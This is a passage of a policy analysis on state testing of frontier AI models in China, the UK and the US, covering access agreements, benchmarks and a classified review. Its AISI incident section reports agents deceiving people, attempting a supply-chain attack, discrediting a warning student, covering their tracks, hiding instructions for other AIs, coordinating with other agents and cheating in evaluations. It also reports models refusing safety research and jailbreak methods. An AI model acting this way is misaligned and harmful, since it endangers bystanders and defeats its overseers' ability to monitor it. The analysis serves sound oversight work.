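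Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a CAC technical centre, said there was an urgent need to develop regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The filing standard already requires companies to check regularly for backdoors, but his remarks suggest that neither companies nor the state yet do enough of this testing.

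In the same CNR report, Li Yangchun, of a research institute that helped to prepare the new framework, said that assessment should combine companies' own tests, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, and that the tests should change as the technology does. China could already impose all three through filing. It could start by requiring the few developers at the frontier to hand over versions of their models without safeguards, for tests that specialists at the state laboratories already know how to run.

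## Voluntary access for the UK AI Security Institute

AISI has specialists who test models for dangerous capabilities, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Chinese officials, by contrast, can hold up a product but mostly test the content of its output. The UK government set AISI up in November 2023. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, as the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. Its annual funding is £80 million, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

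### How AISI obtains a model

AISI relies on agreements with developers and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it agreed to work with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. Companies have an incentive to take part because they get free testing and hear about weaknesses while they can still fix them.

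AISI often gets far more access than a customer does. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, unreleased configurations and internal security information. The researchers also had early versions of the safeguards and data from the classifiers, the programs that screen for harmful requests and answers. For cyber tests, AISI can have a developer's classifiers switched off altogether.

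In 2024 UK AISI described a pilot with three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If they show a worrying jump in ability, testers spend another one to two weeks on that area, working out better prompts and attack strategies by hand. The most thorough level takes several weeks and can include studies of how much a model helps people with a task. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which on that schedule would have been enough for automated tests and little else.

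AISI gives its findings to the developer first, and the public may see some of them later. By February 2024, it had begun testing models before their release. That autumn, it ran its first joint tests with its American counterpart, now called CAISI. The two institutes published results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December.

### What AISI cannot do

AISI cannot compel access, delay a release or publish everything it finds. In January 2026 a member of Parliament pointed out that Google DeepMind had let AISI test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan cited commercial and security sensitivities and replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". He added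 that AISI aims to publish results where possible.

Narayan was more forthcoming on 8 July, when he told Parliament that AISI received recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He did not mention xAI or Meta, which leaves Parliament unable to tell whether AISI had access to their models.

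Two months later Anthropic, one of the three companies, did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and the decision caused concern in the government and at AISI, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. Only selected American organisations could use the model at first. But Anthropic had also restricted its predecessor, Mythos 5, to selected American organisations and still let AISI test it. Ticong could find no public explanation for the difference. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies.

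On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent the previous few weeks working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He said AISI was now evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A regulator with a legal right to access the models would not have needed to spend weeks working to keep it. The mention of the US government also suggests that a company's consent may no longer be enough for access.

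AISI has no say over the release of the models it tests, so a company could launch one even if AISI's staff concluded that it was too dangerous to sell. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the company and the public body disagree about safety.

### What the access has produced

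AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, drawing on two years of evaluations of more than 30 models. In cyber security, models could complete about half of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, compared with about a tenth in early 2024. In biology and chemistry, models outperformed PhD-level experts on some of AISI's questions. Testers needed far longer to get past the newest safeguards than earlier ones, but they still found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested.

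AISI runs the same tests on competing developers' models, so it can see how fast the whole field is moving. No single developer could do this, because each has early access only to its own models. AISI reported in 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, faster than before. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. In December two OpenAI tools broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*.

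AISI has also used early access to test how a model behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. Anthropic gave AISI a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 before release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of that snapshot and three other frontier models in simulated work inside an AI company. Each model acted as a coding assistant and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Whether a model would sabotage research is harder to test than a capability, because a model that could do so might not on that occasion.

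The team found no confirmed case of sabotage, though a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. However, the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part in safety research. Refusal is much less alarming than sabotage, since an engineer can see it and give the job to someone else, but it would still matter to a company that relies on its models for a growing share of its safety work.

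AISI published early results of this work in November 2025 and the full paper in April 2026. Anthropic has given a clearer account of how it used AISI's safeguard tests. Ticong reports that government researchers looked for ways around Anthropic's protections and that Anthropic changed its defences in response.

AISI can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. When it compared them with closed models, it found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If it keeps narrowing, then when AISI finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased closed model, the government will have less time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

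### The cyber tests of July 2026

In late July 2026 AISI wanted to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network on which testers practise attacks, with one it already used. In 122 test runs, it gave seven models tasks such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes two choices that shaped what happened. The testers gave the models open internet access, partly to let them download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both were common practice, because a real attacker would have internet access and would try to get round these filters.

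On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share software. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

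AISI reviewed every run and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about one run in five, but there were so few runs that the 95% interval extends from about 11% to 35%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that the runs were independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts.

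In the most serious incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to plant malicious code in a publicly used open-source project. Attackers value this technique because everyone who installs the software also installs the hidden code. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve its change. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code would install malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent then tried to discredit Demir from another fake account and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

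Agents also sent harmful files to real people and hid instructions where they expected other AI systems to read and follow them. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

#### Why the agents did it

Nobody told the agents to attack real people. AISI concluded that they did so to complete the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, which probably encouraged it to look for one that wasn't permitted. But agents also attacked real people in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The testers had not forbidden the agents to deceive people or to use the internet for anything beyond the task, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions.

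One possible explanation is that the model thought the whole internet was part of the exercise, and AISI's first analysis gave a mixed picture of this. In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which replayed the scenario in simulation. When told that the target was a real, unrelated person, Mythos 5 attacked just as often. Yet when researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful. This makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely.

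Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but their outputs also more often mentioned being tested, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

Anthropic first responded on 4 August by calling for a broader conversation about "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also covered the attacks its models had made in its own tests, acknowledged that both security controls and the model's behaviour had failed. The company paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. In its own simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%, though Anthropic cautioned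 that these rates do not predict real-world behaviour. After studying the AISI transcripts, it described Mythos 5's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

### A tester that found a danger and created one

The incident is a good reason to have state testers. Mythos 5 was already in use at selected organisations when AISI discovered that it would deceive strangers to finish a task. AISI published its report a week after the alert, acknowledged its own mistakes, and said it would work with METR on an independent review. It then used the accident to design a test for other models, and reported on 28 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra had by then been on sale for more than three weeks, so the finding came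 too late to affect the decision to release it.

The incident also shows that a state tester can put the public at risk. The project's maintainer had not agreed to take part in a government experiment. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. It had reason to reconsider, because on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it had reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, so it caught the agent through general checks on network traffic.

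Similar failures have occurred in tests run by private companies. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. According to eWeek, Meta disclosed that a misconfiguration at Irregular, a private testing firm, had given one of Meta's models access to the internet, where it exploited a flaw in an outside service. Moving tests to a different kind of organisation would therefore not remove the hazard.

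Testers may not need to accept such risks if simulations can reveal the same behaviour. The replays suggest that simulations often can, since Mythos 5 attacked readily in them too. But the researchers knew what to simulate only because an agent had already done it on the open internet. Testers who block internet access give up some chance of discovering behaviour they didn't expect. That loss seems worth accepting when testing models that can hack, given how close some of these attacks came to succeeding.

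AISI is building controls that let an agent reach only parts of the internet, and it now requires testers to justify any internet access. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks to ensure that every task has a permitted solution. When it published its findings, AISI had scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts for incidents it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

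### The argument over a statutory power

British ministers have wavered over whether to give the state a legal right to test AI models. In July Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation. In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A week later the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and energy.

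Accounts of the amendment differ widely. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government presented it as a way to learn from AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith (2026) writes in a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them test their own models and penalise those that refuse. A developer could come within its scope if, for example, an energy company used its model. Even on Smith's reading, the power looks like a poor substitute for early access, because it depends on an essential service using the model and so would mostly apply once the model was on the market.

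The Commons committee wanted something broader. In November it listed ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of a legal power to access models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, safety evidence before release, and a power to stop a release. The committee argued that government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. It also acknowledged that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

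On 5 December, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, told the Doha Forum that "released models cannot be recalled" and asked developers to let independent researchers test models before release (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She compared such testing to safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and wanted it to cover open-weight models too.

The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law alone. The Guardian reported that officials also feared a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American models.

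Reynolds and the officials worry that companies might decide not to sell some models to British customers or might stop giving AISI early access. The evidence for the first worry is limited. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU's AI Act and its other digital rules may each explain some of the difference. Companies held models back from Britain even though it has no frontier AI law.

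The second fear is more plausible, because AISI depends on goodwill and a company that resents a new law can easily withdraw it. But a statutory power would replace that goodwill with a right of access, at least to models sold in Britain. And Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 when Britain had no such law, so avoiding legislation does not guarantee access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that AISI's way of working was already under threat, and argues that it should prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading developers.

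Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU's AI Act already does this for Europe. Britain's market is much smaller, so a company could leave it more easily. A law would also have to define what counts as the model. The government would learn little about an agent with passwords, tools and an internet connection by testing a language model alone, and the July incident involved such agents.

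The government would rather start with an international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes the compact will cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification. He has kept open the option of introducing protections in Britain before the negotiations end. If several large markets required the same tests, a company could not avoid them by staying out of Britain. Such an agreement could take years, and until then AISI will have to keep asking for access to each new model.

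## Voluntary access and classified review in the United States

The US government also needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, at least on paper. One of its two testers is CAISI, a small civilian centre within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The other is the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive government networks. In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA's director the main say in a classified review of how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. Several of CAISI's test reports are public, but the administration has kept the rules of the classified review secret.

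### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements applied before and after a model's release. They did not provide for making the tests public, and they did not include other frontier developers.

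The Trump administration renamed the institute, and observers expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The institute still continued to test models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan.

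NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the best public outline of the work. When it was published, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies could join the tests, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN that only a government can properly measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

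The American and British institutes' joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 is one of the few tests of an unreleased American model that the public can read about. During a limited period of access, their staff ran separate but complementary tests in cyberattack, biology, and software and AI development, and gave OpenAI the findings before it released the model (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). OpenAI could have changed its plans in response, but the agreement did not oblige it to. The technical report describes the tested model as "a version of" o1, so it is unclear how closely it matched the one that customers received.

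Testing can also improve a product. In 2025, work with CAISI revealed two previously unknown vulnerabilities in an OpenAI agent that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other safeguards. Researchers then combined the flaws with a known hijacking technique that corrupts the text an agent works from. A sophisticated attacker could have used this combination to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

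OpenAI presents this work, along with joint attempts to get past its safeguards against biological misuse, as an example of voluntary collaboration that improved security. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes similar work by both institutes with Anthropic. These successes are credible because a working attack is hard to dispute and the developer confirmed it. But both sides are also happy to publish findings like these, and the public would be less likely to hear about a flaw that the developer could not fix or did not accept.

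### Testing Chinese models without consent

The Beijing company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published a full assessment on 17 July without needing the company's consent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its method in far more detail than anything the government has published about its recent tests of unreleased American models.

CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the test questions or change the model during the test. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. For tasks that require an agent, it used simple standard scaffolding and fixed limits, such as 300 messages for each attempt to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw).

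The hardest cyber test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixed the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI scores how far the model gets, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

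| Test | Skill | GLM-5.2 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Writing exploits | 21 | 57 | 38 | 41 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39 | 66 | 48 | 71 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 42 | 80 | 61 | 78 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 93 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

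GLM-5.2 matches the American models in school mathematics, where all of them score near the maximum, but is well behind them in hacking. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its cyber abilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, which is consistent with AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap.

CAISI needed the cooperation of American developers to make this comparison, because it tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their filters switched off, and customers cannot get those versions. The models still had their refusal training, so the scores may understate what they can do. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place, although anyone who downloads the model can remove it. The training probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's exploit scores, because the model refused none of the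 ten exploit-writing tasks on which CAISI counted refusals.

In its safeguard tests, CAISI used the publicly available versions of the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added a published jailbreak. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

#### Putting models on one scale

CAISI combines results from many tests into one number with a method from human examinations, item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance p of solving the task depends only on the difference between them:

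p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A computer then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI estimated overall ability using 15 benchmarks and 35 models. Because the method estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models that did not all take the same tests.

CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. It scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

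A single number hides differences between skills, as an overall pass mark does in China's content test. A model with GLM-5.2's profile would look closer to the frontier if the mix of tasks contained more mathematics and less hacking. CAISI partly addresses this by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks.

#### The joint test of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model and four days before it planned to publish the weights. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests, citing how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3's overall cyber score therefore rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

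Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In CAISI's own report, GLM-5.2 had scored 21% on the same benchmark, so a difference of a few points between models should not count for much. But the most capable models achieved full control, the ability to run any code, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

The institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of the ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. That success shows that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once it has a way in. The simulated network had no staff or software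 defending it, so the result is weaker evidence of what the model could do against a well-run company.

CAISI's tests of Chinese models also cover politics. Its evaluation of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking includes a "CCP alignment score", which measures how closely a model's answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Chinese officials check the same models during filing for answers that depart from those positions.

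### CAISI's place in the government

The May announcement disappeared from CAISI's website within days. Gold reports in *It feels like early COVID* (CNN, August 2026) that the White House asked for its deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of meetings between agencies.

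In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports came out in July, so the pause was either short or partial. Both models are Chinese, so the reports do not show that CAISI was free to publish tests of American ones.

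CAISI is also small, with a staff of about 30 and roughly $15 million for the year, a third of it from a loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's director after four days. Transformer also reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported findings that the companies did not publish, but the comparison suggests that money and staff matter at least as much as being in the developers' home country.

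By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name the NSA (2026) also uses in its press releases. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of cyber, biological and chemical risks, which suggests that others do the classified work.

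The centre has also resumed publishing guidance. It worked with the NSA and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, to issue ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent under test acts in the real world against its users' intentions. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives a person with a task.

On 8 November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. The story raised concerns about the centre's independence. Being close to the president may help a technical body get its results noticed, but it may also make it harder to report something the president does not want to hear.

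### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies, led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for using it.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is training is a "covered frontier model". Officials test the model against the classified benchmark, and the NSA director decides after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and CISA. The government does not publish the benchmark's danger threshold. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how close its model came to the threshold.

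If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. These organisations receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as candidates for access to such models. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

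The order does not specify what happens if the model does badly. It sets no failing grade, requires no safeguards and grants no power to delay a release. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The order's benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, and the government would learn of the danger only through the centre's separate agreements or from the developer. The Congressional Research Service warns that a major developer might also decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about the most powerful models would attract spies and hackers.

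### A framework the public cannot read

The administration finished the framework on schedule. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August and said the administration would discuss the framework with industry partners the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not published it on 10 September.

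Some companies know much more about the review framework than others. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration's preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the text published. A small developer planning to publish its weights has good reason to want to see the rules, since it cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

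The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and soon received 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes images of the pages, which show that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. In the autumn the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

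The list of participants is not public either. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The secrecy also affects Britain, which has had to work with the US government to keep AISI's early access to frontier models. If the US government now helps choose who sees a covered model first, AISI may need US approval as well as the developer's, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the framework.

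### Whether the review is still voluntary

The order's promise not to license models applies only to its own section on frontier models. It does not limit the government's existing powers under other laws, and the administration used one of them about two weeks after Trump signed the order.

In mid-June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its publicly available counterpart, Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the controls limited both models to US citizens and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Gold reports that officials worried about ways around the models' safeguards. At about the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its strongest model to government-approved partners. Anthropic called the action overblown and without technical basis, and OpenAI said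 the approach was not sustainable. Both companies later released their models widely.

Testing seems to have played a small part in these decisions. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the outcome and attributes it to a contest between the president's advisers and business leaders. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. A company in Anthropic's position would have reason to cooperate with a review, if only to have technical evidence to support its case next time.

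Earlier in the year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. A federal court later ordered the removal of that label, and a related case was still pending in August. The dispute was not about testing, but other developers could see that refusing the government might lead to similar treatment.

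The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a gentler form of pressure. Voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to become standards that everyone is expected to meet, and a company that stays out may look careless, especially after an accident.

The Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on 6 December, goes much further. It reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or say whether their developers agreed, and he quotes no official confirming or denying the claim. The administration's public statements that weekend concerned a different part of the story, OpenAI and Anthropic's discovery of weaknesses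 in some widely used encryption.

VandeHei's account is plausible after the events of June, but a single report without names is weak evidence. "Rejected" could mean that officials forbade a release, which would amount to the licensing that the order disclaims. It could also mean that they advised against a release and the company agreed, which is roughly how AISI would like developers to respond to its advice. VandeHei does not link the claim to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI says it held back because of its own safety tests. Because the system is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company held back a model out of its own caution or at the government's request.

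A company can probably still decline the review without breaking any law, but it is much less certain that it could then release a powerful model without interference. The best evidence would be a developer that had done so, but outsiders cannot look for one because the government does not disclose who takes part. For the few largest developers, which sell to the government and have seen it use export controls, the review is probably voluntary in form only. A smaller company with no federal contracts may be freer to decline.

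If the government does block models in practice, developers lack the protections that usually come with a licensing law, such as reasons for a refusal and a right to appeal. The order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue merely because officials had ignored the ban on mandatory licensing. The company might challenge a particular export control under other laws, but it would have little to challenge if officials quietly asked it to delay a model.

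### One official sets and applies the standard

Under the order, several agencies develop the benchmark, but the NSA director makes the final determination. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this concentration of authority because nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. If NSA testers allowed a model too few commands, as the first team did in the example of the forty networks, a dangerous model could escape review. The director must consult other officials, but they work for the same president and have no veto.

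Keeping the test tasks secret is reasonable because developers might otherwise train their models on them. By CAISI's own figures, GLM-5.2 scored only about four percentage points below Opus 4.6 on a public test of software engineering, but about 18 points below it on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Training on the public questions may not explain all of the difference, since the two tests measure somewhat different skills. Publishing a cyber benchmark would also show hostile governments which attacks worry American officials most.

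The encryption episode also supports the case for secrecy. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because it feared that China would steal it. The companies might have said less if they had expected every such disclosure to become public.

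None of this is a reason to keep the framework itself secret. The government could publish how long reviews last, how a developer can contest a designation and how many models officials have asked companies to delay, without revealing any test tasks. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel in the case, told Marcus that criteria known only to a few powerful people invite corruption and avoidable mistakes. The White House's defenders argue that fixed rules would soon be out of date, according to Gold, but agencies can revise published rules.

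The Federation of American Scientists proposes to keep the benchmark classified but have federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. The Defense Department would appoint the centres, which already have secure facilities and suitable staff and do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The weakness is that the centres depend on the government, and the Defense Department would be choosing who checks the work of its own agency, the NSA.

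Not everyone in the administration wants the NSA to do the testing. Some of Gold's sources said CAISI was the only agency with the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. VandeHei, however, says only the NSA has the people and skills to test the top models. Both could be partly right, since CAISI knows how to evaluate language models and the NSA knows how to attack well-defended networks.

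The NSA also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum signed three days after the order tells the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The agencies reviewing a model may therefore also be customers who want it quickly. Foreign developers have a further reason for caution, because submitting their models to an American signals intelligence agency could, as Ropes & Gray notes, cause them trouble with their own governments. The classified review is therefore likely to cover mainly American models, and the government will learn about many foreign ones by downloading them.

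## Independent evaluators inside the developers

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside organisations work inside the companies. These evaluators can see how a developer trains, tests and uses its models, while a government tester who receives only a model cannot. Unlike the NSA, they also publish findings. But no law gives them a right to this access, which depends on terms the companies accepted.

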